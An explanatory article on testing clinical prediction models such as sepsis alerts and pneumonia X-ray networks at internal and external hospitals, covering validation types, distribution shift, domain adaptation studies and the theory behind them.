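# Evaluating clinical AI models at internal and external hospitals together

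## Where clinical models are used and what testing them means

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition or will develop one. Some models are short formulas a doctor could work out on paper. Others are machine-learning programs that run inside a hospital's electronic health record and score every patient every 15 minutes. Doctors and nurses use the results to decide whom to examine first, whom to scan and whom to treat.

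Detecting sepsis is one of the best-known uses of clinical models. Sepsis is an overwhelming immune response to an infection that can lead to organ failure and death, and it is hard to diagnose early because its signs vary from patient to patient. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built an alert for it called the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System. More than 4,000 clinicians at five hospitals used it while treating 590,000 patients, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Johns Hopkins AI System Catches Sepsis Sooner*. Bayesian Health now sells the system, and the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Cleveland Clinic (2025) was using it in thirteen of its hospitals by September 2025 and planned to add others in Ohio and Florida. MedCity News (2026) also lists Johns Hopkins,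 University of Rochester Medicine and MemorialCare as users.

So the same product scores patients both in the health system that built it and in systems that later became customers. Whoever is responsible for it needs to know whether it works in both. Cleveland Clinic, which has invested in Bayesian Health, reported a ten-fold drop in false alerts and 46% more cases found in a pilot at its Fairview Hospital. But the pilot compared the alert with older rule-based tools, so it does not show whether the alert works as well in Cleveland as at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore.

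A hospital is an *internal site* for a model if its data were used to develop or tune that model, and an *external site* otherwise. Ownership doesn't matter, so a hospital that a health system has just bought is external to the models the system built earlier without its data. An external site can also become internal. If a vendor updates the model's parameters with a hospital's own records (site-specific tuning), that hospital is an internal site for the updated version.

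### Measuring an alert

Most alerts fire when a model's score passes a threshold. Each patient then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the alert fired and whether the patient had the condition. One model used this way is version 2 of the sepsis model from Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic health records. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the model at four US health systems. The counts below apply the rates from the University of Michigan to 10,000 encounters (visits or stays).

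| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 246 | 1,630 | 1,876 |
| No alert | 164 | 7,960 | 8,124 |
| Total | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of sepsis cases for which the alert fires, here 246 of 410, or 60%. Wong and colleagues fixed this figure in advance by choosing the threshold that produced it at each health system. *Specificity* is the share of patients without sepsis for whom the alert stays off, here 7,960 of 9,590, or 83%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct, here 246 of 1,876, or 13%, so staff at Michigan would answer seven or eight alerts to find one case.

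Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is, its *prevalence*:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Halving the sepsis rate in the table while keeping sensitivity and specificity the same lowers the share of correct alerts from 13% to 7%, even though the model is unchanged.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Medical statisticians also call it the c statistic. A model can have a higher AUROC at one hospital than at another but a lower positive predictive value. At MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.92, and 20%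 of its alerts were correct. At Oregon Health & Science University, its AUROC was 0.85, but 26% of its alerts were correct, largely because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

Neither number measures *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the condition. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC showed no steady decline in those years, so the model still ranked patients about as well as before, even though its average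 predicted risk had risen to more than twice the death rate.

### Internal, temporal and external validation

This kind of testing is usually called validation. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object that people wrongly take "validated" to mean approved. The word means only that someone tested the model, possibly with poor results.

Testing a model on the patients it learned from is the weakest test. Collins and colleagues fitted models to samples of different sizes from a large trauma trial, then scored each model on its own sample. With plenty of data, the AUROC settled at 0.815. With small samples, it ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was usually too high. *Internal validation* corrects for this bias. The developers either test the model on patients held back from the development hospitals, or repeatedly refit it on resampled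 data and measure how much the score drops.

Duke University's sepsis model went through all the main kinds of test. In *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020) used 42,979 admissions to one academic hospital between October 2014 and December 2015. They trained the model on 80% of the admissions, chose its settings with another 10%, and kept the last 10% unseen for the final evaluation, where the AUROC was 0.88. They then ran a *temporal validation*, which tests a model at the same hospital on patients from a later period. For this they used 39,786 emergency department encounters from 2018. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, Duke University Hospital switched the system on in November 2018, and the emergency departments at Duke Raleigh and Duke Regional followed in June 2019. The development data came from a single hospital,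 so Duke Raleigh and Duke Regional were external sites, though they had the same owner.

*External validation* tests a model on patients from hospitals that were not involved in its development. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the Duke model on 205,005 past encounters at Summa Health in north-east Ohio. Summa has four emergency departments, two that belong to hospitals and two that stand alone, according to the preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2024). The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four. Several of the authors work at Duke, and three work for Cohere Med, the company that licensed the model.

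The Duke and Summa figures come from different groups of patients, so they don't show that the model works better in Ohio than in Durham. The 0.88 comes from patients sick enough for Duke to admit them, while the Summa figures come from nearly every adult who came in. People who soon go home are mostly easy to rank below people with sepsis, which raises the AUROC. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how large this effect can be at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. Their sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.89 over all encounters and 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

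Methodologists disagree about whether temporal validation is internal or external. Van Calster and colleagues count it as external. Collins and colleagues count splitting a development dataset by date, or by hospital, as internal validation. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, rates a temporal test as weak evidence, and Wang, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUC*, call a test at other hospitals more stringent than a temporal one. Under either classification, a temporal test takes place at an internal site. *Local validation* is a separate concept, in which a hospital tests a model on its own patients before or after it starts using the model. Any hospital can do this, but many do not. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 70.7% of US hospitals that used machine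 learning in 2024 evaluated accuracy for all or most of their models, and 58.1% carried out evaluation and monitoring after launch.

### How hospitals differ

Conditions differ between hospitals even when they all follow the same rules about which patients to include. One difference is *case mix*, the make-up of a hospital's patients by age, illness and severity. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours in which patients' average age was 43 at one large centre and 56 at another. Prevalence varies too. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found sepsis in 3.9% of encounters at the academic hospitals, 2.3% at the community hospitals and 0.9% at the small critical access hospitals.

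Hospitals also differ in how they produce their data. Zvuloni, Celi and Behar (2023), in *Generalization in medical AI*, name hardware, image resolution and the placement of leads on the body as sources of change. Record-keeping can matter as much as equipment. In another ovarian tumour study, the recorded share of patients using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, and a follow-up survey found that the clinicians with high rates had asked about it more thoroughly.

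Treatment practices also differ between hospitals. Among five Dutch hospitals that replace heart valves through a catheter, one inserted the catheter through the groin artery in 95.3% of patients and another in 55.8%. Hospitals may also define the predicted outcome differently. Bedoya and colleagues point out that sepsis has no gold-standard definition. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and got sepsis rates of 2.9%, 1.2% and 2.0%. The AUROCs for a single model were 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85, respectively.

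A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it is used on. If X is the patient information given to the model and Y is the outcome, *covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of X, such as older patients, and *prevalence shift* is a change in how often Y occurs. *Concept drift* is a change in the relation between X and Y. Two patients with identical records then have different risks at different hospitals, perhaps because one hospital treats earlier or labels the outcome more strictly. Hospitals usually differ in several of these ways at once, but the distinction matters because a model that had captured the true relation between X and Y would stay calibrated under a pure covariate shift and lose calibration under concept drift. Its AUROC could change in either case, because patients who are more alike are harder to rank, as Van Calster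 and colleagues explain.

### Outside hospitals and unfamiliar patients

"External" describes where a patient was treated, while *out-of-distribution* means that the patient does not resemble the data the model was developed on. The opposite is *in-distribution*. Researchers often infer whether patients are in-distribution from where they were treated. *Experts' cognition-driven ensemble deep learning for external validation* (2023), a study of predicting breast cancer's response to chemotherapy from tissue slides, assumes that the internal test slides match the training slides and that slides from a separate collection do not. The first assumption is reasonable when the slides are drawn at random from one collection, but the second is a guess unless someone measures the difference.

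Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, did measure it, in the Dutch heart-valve data. They took the five hospitals with the most patients, 10,693 in all, and trained a model on four of them to predict death within 30 days, leaving out a different hospital each time. They also trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs the records of familiar kinds of patient well and unfamiliar kinds badly, so its error measures how far a patient is from the development data. They sorted the left-out hospital's patients into familiar and unfamiliar using a cut-off at the 90th percentile of that error.

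The unfamiliar group was fairly small at two of the five hospitals and a substantial part of the patients at the other three. Each hospital took a turn as the external one, so the label "external" did not show how large its unfamiliar group was. At every hospital, the model did markedly worse on the unfamiliar group by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and what happened. Some of that may come from the measure, since even a well-calibrated model tends to have a higher Brier score where more patients die, and unusual patients may be sicker. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also concede that there is no natural line between similar and different patients, so the size of each group depends partly on the chosen cut-off. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) warns that a model can do well on the groups of patients that the training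 hospital also had and still fail on groups found only at the new one.

An internal hospital's patients can also come to differ from those in the development data. Van Calster and colleagues cite kidney injury models that were developed on patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested on similar patients up to 2012. Over that period, the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and later patients were older and more often had diabetes or a history of cancer. The AUROC held at about 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital can also cause a shift by using a model for a wider group of patients. In Duke's development data, which covered only admitted patients, 19.0% had sepsis. In the same hospital's 2018 data, which also included emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, the figure was 6.4%.

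A health system that runs one model in both settings therefore has familiar and unfamiliar patients in each, and addresses alone don't show the proportions. *Joint evaluation* means testing one fixed version of the model at internal and external sites and reporting both results. Tests of domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to a new data source, usually report only performance on that source. The argument for the extra work is that neither result can stand in for the other. Good performance at home does not establish good performance elsewhere, and a model that does well elsewhere, or has been adjusted to do so, may have become worse at home. If one result did reliably predict the other, a health system could save the cost of half the testing.

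## How this differs from testing domain adaptation

Research on domain adaptation already has a standard test for a model that moves to a new setting. A *domain* is a distribution of inputs and outcomes, which in medicine usually means the patients of one hospital. The *source domain* supplies records labelled with the outcome, and the *target domain* is where the researchers want the model to work. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) uses a hospital in Budapest as the source and one in Long Beach, California, as the target. A simple classifier trained on the Budapest patients uses age and cholesterol to separate people with heart disease from healthy people. The Long Beach patients differ in age, so the same dividing line suits them badly.

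A study of domain adaptation usually runs like this:

1. The researchers collect labelled records from a source hospital.
2. They collect records from one target hospital, with few outcomes or none.
3. They train or adjust a model on both sets of records.
4. They score the adapted model on target patients whose outcomes they kept out of training.
5. They compare that score with the score of the same model without adaptation, and often with a model trained on the target hospital's own outcomes.

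Outcomes are scarce in step 2 because a new hospital can export vital signs and laboratory results in bulk, but someone has to review charts to establish who had sepsis. When the target hospital supplies no outcomes at all, the method is *unsupervised* domain adaptation. Chaddad, Lu and colleagues (2022) find in *Explainable, Domain-Adaptive, and Federated Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that most medical studies take this form. In step 4, researchers can score the model on the same target patients whose unlabelled records they used to adapt it, or on new ones. Only scoring on new patients resembles hospital use, where clinicians apply the model to patients who arrive after the adaptation.

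The protocol is usually an internal validation, although it looks like an external one. Step 3 uses the target hospital's records to tune the model, even if it doesn't use their outcomes, so both hospitals are internal sites for the adapted model and the study has no external site. Step 4 then scores the model on held-back patients at one of the two hospitals, and results for the other often go unreported.

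### Medical examples

*Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Time Series* (Ozyurt, Feuerriegel and Zhang, 2022) uses two public databases of intensive-care stays. MIMIC-IV has 49,351 stays from Boston, and AmsterdamUMCdb (AUMC) has 19,840 from Amsterdam. Each stay includes 41 hourly measurements, such as heart rate and lactate. One task was to predict *decompensation*, defined here as death within the next 24 hours. The researchers used 70% of each hospital's patients for training, 15% for validation and 15% for the final test.

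Their method, CLUDA, trains a neural network to turn each record into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and a classifier to predict the outcome from that list. The classifier sees only Boston outcomes. Three other parts of the training try to make it work in Amsterdam as well:

- A separate network tries to guess from the representation which hospital a patient came from, and the first network learns to make the guess fail.
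- The method makes two altered copies of each record, for instance by hiding a stretch of time or adding noise, and pulls their representations together. This pushes the network to keep what is characteristic of the patient.
- It pulls each Amsterdam patient's representation towards that of the most similar Boston patient.

On the Amsterdam test patients, a model trained in Boston without adaptation had an AUROC of 0.771 for decompensation, and CLUDA had 0.791. A model trained on Amsterdam's own outcomes had 0.813, which the researchers treat as a ceiling. They report that CLUDA fills 47.6% of the gap, which is (0.791 − 0.771) ÷ (0.813 − 0.771). The best competing method filled 16.7%. The researchers acknowledge that the ceiling is loose. CLUDA reached 0.825 on Amsterdam patients when it had Amsterdam's outcomes and Boston's unlabelled records. With 0.825 as the ceiling, CLUDA without Amsterdam's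 outcomes would fill 37% of the gap.

None of these percentages are for Boston. Unlike many such studies, this one also scored the adapted models on Boston test patients, and it shows those results in grey beside the main ones. The table includes some of these Boston results for models trained on Boston outcomes and adapted to Amsterdam. VRADA and CDAN are older methods that also train against a network that predicts which hospital the data came from.

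| Task | Method | AUROC in Boston | AUROC in Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompensation | No adaptation | 0.831 | 0.771 |
| | CLUDA | 0.832 | 0.791 |
| | VRADA | 0.817 | 0.773 |
| Death during the stay | No adaptation | 0.831 | 0.709 |
| | CLUDA | 0.836 | 0.739 |
| | CDAN | 0.776 | 0.716 |

CLUDA gained in Amsterdam and lost nothing in Boston. On the mortality task, CDAN gained 0.007 in Amsterdam but lost 0.055 in Boston, even though the researchers had chosen part of each method's settings by its score on Boston validation patients. None of the other ten methods lost more than 0.004 in Boston on that task. Adaptation therefore need not reduce performance at the source hospital, but you can't tell from the target score alone when it has.

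In *AutoAdapt*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) assume that the target hospital can supply a small number of labelled patients. They first trained four versions of a network, one general and three specialising in deterioration, circulatory decline and respiratory decline. The training data were bedside-monitor signals from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. The main target is ALOTT, a database from an intensive-care unit at a different hospital. For each prediction task, the method gets 64 labelled patients from ALOTT, half with the event and half without.

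AutoAdapt chooses among adaptation *recipes*, each of which sets which version of the network to start from, how much of it to update, how to sample and weight the 64 patients, and whether to use monitor signals, health-record data or both. The system fits each recipe on some of the 64 patients and checks it on the rest, rotating so that each patient is held out once. It then combines the recipes with weights based on those checks. If there is too little evidence, it uses a default recipe, as it always did, for example, when only one patient was positive. The researchers fixed all of this before they scored a separate group of patients from the new site.

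Wang, Peng and colleagues' method had an average AUROC of 0.701 on the six main ALOTT tasks, against 0.656 for the best competing method. Over all twenty tasks, its average was 0.686, against 0.652 for the previous best on the same patients. They used ALOTT to develop the method, so these figures may somewhat overstate its performance.

They report no result for the adapted predictors on MIMIC-III patients. Their second experiment uses patients from the source hospital, in MIMIC-IV, but they fitted new predictors to small groups of these patients instead of testing the predictors they had adapted to ALOTT.

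Sometimes the team that adapts a model cannot test it on the source hospital's patients. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dual-Reference Source-Free Active Domain Adaptation for Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Tumor Segmentation*, collected MRI scans of 1,057 patients from five Chinese hospitals and adapted a model that outlines tumours for radiotherapy. Their method is *source-free*, meaning the adapting team receives the trained model but no scans from the hospital that trained it. Radiologists at the target hospital outline a few well-chosen scans, and the team adjusts the model on those. The researchers warn that adjusting a model on so few scans can make it lose useful knowledge it already had. The source scans stay at the source hospital for privacy reasons, so only that hospital could check for this loss, by running the adapted model on its own patients.

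### What each kind of study reports

Domain adaptation is closely related to domain generalisation and test-time adaptation. Domain generalisation trains a model on data from several hospitals in the hope that it will work at an unseen one without adjustment. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model to unlabelled patients as it scores them. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe one such method, which re-estimates some of the network's internal averages on the incoming scans and adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. Confident predictions can still be wrong, so this method also needs testing against known outcomes.

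| Approach | What it uses from the new hospital | What happens to the model | Usual headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Unlabelled records, or a few labelled ones | Researchers adjust it before use | Score at the target hospital |
| Domain generalisation | Nothing | It stays as trained | Score at a hospital left out of training |
| Test-time adaptation | Unlabelled records as they arrive | It changes during use | Score on the incoming patients |
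| Joint evaluation | Labelled records, for testing only | It stays fixed | Scores at internal and external sites, side by side |

Joint evaluation is only a test, whereas the other rows are ways to build or adjust a model, each with a customary test. Evaluators can apply joint evaluation to a model built in any of these ways. Test-time adaptation takes some care because the model keeps changing. Evaluators have to either freeze a copy at a stated date or replay each hospital's patients in order with the updating rule switched on.

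A joint evaluation of a model after domain adaptation requires at least three hospitals. The source and target hospitals are both internal sites, so a third must serve as the external site.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a hospital network has 1,000 sepsis cases a year, 800 at its home hospitals and 200 at a hospital it has just bought. Its sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 0.70 at the home hospitals and 0.50 at the new one. The network adapts the alert to the new hospital and then uses the adapted version everywhere. The number of false alerts stays the same throughout.

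| Version in use | Sensitivity at home | Sensitivity at the new hospital | Cases found at home | Cases found at the new hospital | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original everywhere | 0.70 | 0.50 | 560 | 100 | 660 |
| Adapted everywhere | 0.62 | 0.66 | 496 | 132 | 628 |
| Original at home, adapted at the new hospital | 0.70 | 0.66 | 560 | 132 | 692 |

A domain adaptation study would report that sensitivity at the new hospital rose by 16 points, from 0.50 to 0.66. That means 32 more cases found there each year. But sensitivity fell by 8 points at the home hospitals, which have four times as many cases, so they miss 64 more each year. The network as a whole misses 32 more cases a year than before.

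Whether the network detects more cases overall depends on how many cases each hospital sees. With 500 cases on each side, the same changes in sensitivity would detect 80 more cases at the new hospital and 40 fewer at the home hospitals, a net gain of 40. The two effects cancel when home hospitals see two-thirds of the cases. A network that knows about the 16-point gain but not the 8-point loss can't tell whether it would detect more cases or fewer.

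The last row of the table gives the best total, 692 cases. To reach it, the network must run two versions of the alert and know how the original performs at the internal hospital.

### What theory guarantees

Theorists have asked how much the error in one domain can reveal about the error in another. The best-known answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a classifier that answers yes or no and define its error as the share of patients it gets wrong. Apart from a term for the limited size of the samples, their result is:

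target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + λ

The *distance* measures how different the two groups of patients are, based on how often classifiers in the family under consideration disagree with each other. Each pair of classifiers has one disagreement rate on source patients and another on target patients. The distance is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair. Researchers can estimate it from unlabelled records because disagreement doesn't depend on the true outcome.

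The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can achieve. It is large when no one classifier suits both hospitals, for example because they define sepsis differently and so label nearly identical records differently. Computing λ requires outcomes from the target hospital.

The proof takes three steps. Call the classifier that achieves λ the joint best.

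1. On target patients, a classifier's error is at most the joint best's error plus the rate at which the two disagree.
2. That disagreement rate is at most the rate on source patients plus half the distance.
3. On source patients, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the bound.

If the source error is 5%, half the distance is 8 points and λ is 4 points, the target error is at most 17%. This bound is less useful than it seems when the condition is rare. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of encounters involved sepsis, so an alert that never fired would have an error of only 4.1%.

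The bound is the theoretical basis for much of domain adaptation. Researchers train a representation that shrinks the distance while keeping the source error low, hoping that the target error will fall too. Ben-David and colleagues state the learner's goal as minimising the target error, and a low source error is a means to that goal. They also analyse training on a weighted mix of source and target errors, choosing the weight that gives the best bound for the target. If that weight ends up entirely on the target patients, the source hospital no longer affects the result.

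The inequality holds for every classifier in the family, including one that has become much worse at the source hospital. The same proof works with the two hospitals swapped, so the source error is at most the target error plus half the distance plus λ. This limit is a weak safeguard. If adaptation lowers the target error to 6% in the example, the source error can be as high as 18%, more than three times its original value. Calculating the limit also requires the target error and λ, which are unknown without target outcomes. Measuring the error on source patients is simpler and more exact, since the source hospital already has the labels.

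Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, studied what can go wrong when training succeeds in making two hospitals look the same. Their first example is artificial and uses a single measurement. At the source hospital, the measurement runs from −1 to 0, and patients above −½ have the condition. At the target hospital, it runs from 1 to 2, and patients below 1½ have the condition. A classifier that answers yes between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes at either hospital. If training adds 1 to every source value and subtracts 1 from every target value, both groups run from 0 to 1 and match perfectly, but the sick patients are in the upper half at the source hospital and the lower half at the target. Any classifier is then wrong about each value at exactly one of the two hospitals, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

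They then prove a minimum for the combined error that applies whenever the condition is more common at one hospital than at the other:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (√D_outcome − √D_representation)²

Each D is a *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which measures the difference between two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. D_outcome compares how common the condition is at the two hospitals, and D_representation compares the network's representations of their patients. The result holds as long as D_outcome is at least as large as D_representation. If training aligns the representations perfectly, D_representation is 0 and the minimum is half of D_outcome.

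To compute D_outcome for prevalences of 5% and 20%, take the midpoint, 12.5%, and average how far each hospital is from it:

½ × [0.05 log(0.05 ÷ 0.125) + 0.95 log(0.95 ÷ 0.875)] + ½ × [0.20 log(0.20 ÷ 0.125) + 0.80 log(0.80 ÷ 0.875)]

The calculations here use base-2 logarithms because Zhao and colleagues give 1 as the largest possible value of the divergence. With natural logarithms the maximum would be about 0.69. In base 2 the sum above is 0.039, so the minimum combined error is 0.020. For prevalences of 5% and 50%, D_outcome is 0.205 and the minimum combined error is 0.103. Natural logarithms would have given minimums of 0.014 and 0.071.

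| Prevalence at the two hospitals | Minimum combined error, from the theorem | Minimum combined error, from equal alert rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 0.020 | 0.15 |
| 5% and 50% | 0.103 | 0.45 |

In the first case, the theorem's minimum is only two wrong answers per 100 patients at one hospital if the other has none. Real alerts make far more errors. The Epic sepsis alert at Michigan was wrong about 18% of the time, counting both false alerts and missed cases, so a minimum of 2% would hardly constrain it.

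Zhao and colleagues say that their bound is not necessarily the tightest, and a step in their proof leads to the stronger figures in the last column. If the representations match perfectly and both hospitals use the same classifier, the alert fires for the same share of patients at each. If that share is 5%, the alert must miss sepsis in at least 15 of every 100 patients at the hospital where 20% have it. If the share is 20%, the other hospital gets at least 15 false alerts per 100 patients. Any share in between splits the errors between the two hospitals, and the total is always at least the difference in prevalence.

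This stronger minimum is also small for many pairs of hospitals. In the databases used to test CLUDA, 9.95% of the Boston stays and 8.62% of the Amsterdam stays ended in death, so the minimum for the mortality task is 1.3 points. The theory gives little reason to expect a loss in Boston on that task, and most methods had none. Larger losses are still possible, though, and CDAN had one. Prevalence matters more when the two settings admit very different patients. At Duke, the sepsis rate was 12.6 points higher in the inpatient data than in the later emergency data.

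Zhao and colleagues also trained an adaptation method on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits, which differ in how often each digit occurs. In all four transfers, accuracy on the target rose quickly in fewer than ten rounds of training and then slowly declined. Accuracy on the source training data kept rising throughout, so here too high source accuracy did not prevent the decline on the target.

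Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extend the lower bound to conditions with more than two categories and propose a partial remedy for unequal prevalence, which is to reweight the source patients before aligning the hospitals. With 5% sepsis at the source and 20% at the target, each source patient with sepsis counts four times and each patient without it counts 0.84 times. The weights require the target prevalence, which a hospital without labels doesn't know but can calculate from the alert rate. Suppose an alert has a sensitivity of 60% and fires for 17% of patients without sepsis. If it fires for 25.6% of all patients at the new hospital, the prevalence there is (0.256 − 0.17) ÷ (0.60 − 0.17), or 20%.

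The calculation is correct only if the network's representations of sepsis patients are distributed the same way at both hospitals, and the same is true for patients without sepsis. Different treatment habits or definitions of sepsis break that assumption. The method outperformed standard methods in image-recognition tests with large differences in category frequencies, but a hospital would still have to check the result against real outcomes.

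### When testing only the target is enough

The usual protocol is easiest to justify when the adapted model is a separate copy. If the source hospital keeps its original model and the new hospital uses the adapted one, the adapted copy's performance at the source hospital affects no one's care. In the invented network, this arrangement finds 692 cases, and testing the adapted copy only at the target hospital is appropriate. AutoAdapt fits this description well because it keeps the original networks in a library and builds a new predictor for each task at the target site. Its lack of results for adapted predictors at the source hospital is therefore reasonable.

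This defence covers only the adapted copy. The original still needs a current test at its home hospital, since the network relies on its 0.70 there. The network also has to make sure each hospital runs the right version and keep both versions up to date.

Testing an adapted model only at the target hospital is inadequate when one version serves every site. A vendor may ship a single update to all its customers, or a health system may prefer one alert because its staff and patients move between hospitals. The adapted model then replaces the original at the source hospital, and a test at the target leaves out most of the patients it will score. Some adaptation methods for this situation aim to preserve performance on the source, such as the one in *Unsupervised Domain Expansion for Visual Categorization* (2021), but only a test in both places can show whether they have succeeded.

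## What goes wrong when only one setting is tested

A model tested only at its internal sites can get a high score by recognising the hospital instead of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found neural networks doing this with chest X-rays. They collected 158,323 images from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network run by Indiana University. They trained some neural networks to detect pneumonia, using images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept 20% of the patients at each for testing. They used no Indiana images to train these pneumonia networks, so Indiana was always an external site.

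| Training images | AUROC at NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC on both pooled | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The researchers compared a network's internal and external scores five times, and the external score was clearly lower in three. In the other two comparisons, networks each trained on one hospital's images were tested at Indiana. Their scores also fell, but by little enough that chance could explain it. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the NIH network's score there ran from 0.644 to 0.807, which is too wide to rule out a large drop.

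A developer who trained a network on data from both hospitals and tested it on held-back patients from both would have reported 0.931, but the same network scored 0.815 at Indiana.

### How a network recognises a hospital

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, which often differed between systems. But other parts of the image also identified the system. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were individually enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suspect the cause is small differences in how each hospital takes, processes and compresses its images.

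Knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia because rates differed so much between hospitals. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and the labelling software there also counted reports as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test images.

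That figure follows from how the AUROC compares each positive image with each negative one. Applying each hospital's pneumonia rate to the 30,450 pooled test images gives about 2,870 positive images from Mount Sinai and 265 from NIH. In about 73% of the pairs, the positive image is from Mount Sinai and the negative one is from NIH, and the rule ranks all of these correctly. In about 25%, both images are from the same hospital, and the rule gets half of these right by guessing, so its AUROC is about 0.86. The network trained on both hospitals did only moderately well within each one, with AUROCs of 0.805 and 0.733. To score 0.931 on the pooled images, it must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly.

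Pooling test images from different hospitals can inflate a model's score, even if the model was trained at only one of them. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 on Mount Sinai images and 0.717 on NIH images, but 0.862 on the two sets combined. An evaluator who tests at internal and external sites and then merges the results can therefore report a higher score than the model achieves at any single hospital.

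To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the researchers built five datasets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital system. Pneumonia made up 5% of every dataset, and only the share of cases from each system varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on both pooled | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
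| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well at Indiana as on internal data. A developer choosing among the five on internal results alone would have picked the one that scored 0.899, which did worst at Indiana.

The same thing can happen inside one hospital. A network could tell without error whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department. The researchers later found that the two areas used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could predict it better by recognising the machine. This would also raise the network's score on held-back patients from the same hospital.

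### The first Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals were already using the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model when outside researchers tested it. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, from three sites. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and got 0.63. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). About 12% of alerts were correct. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not already given timely antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

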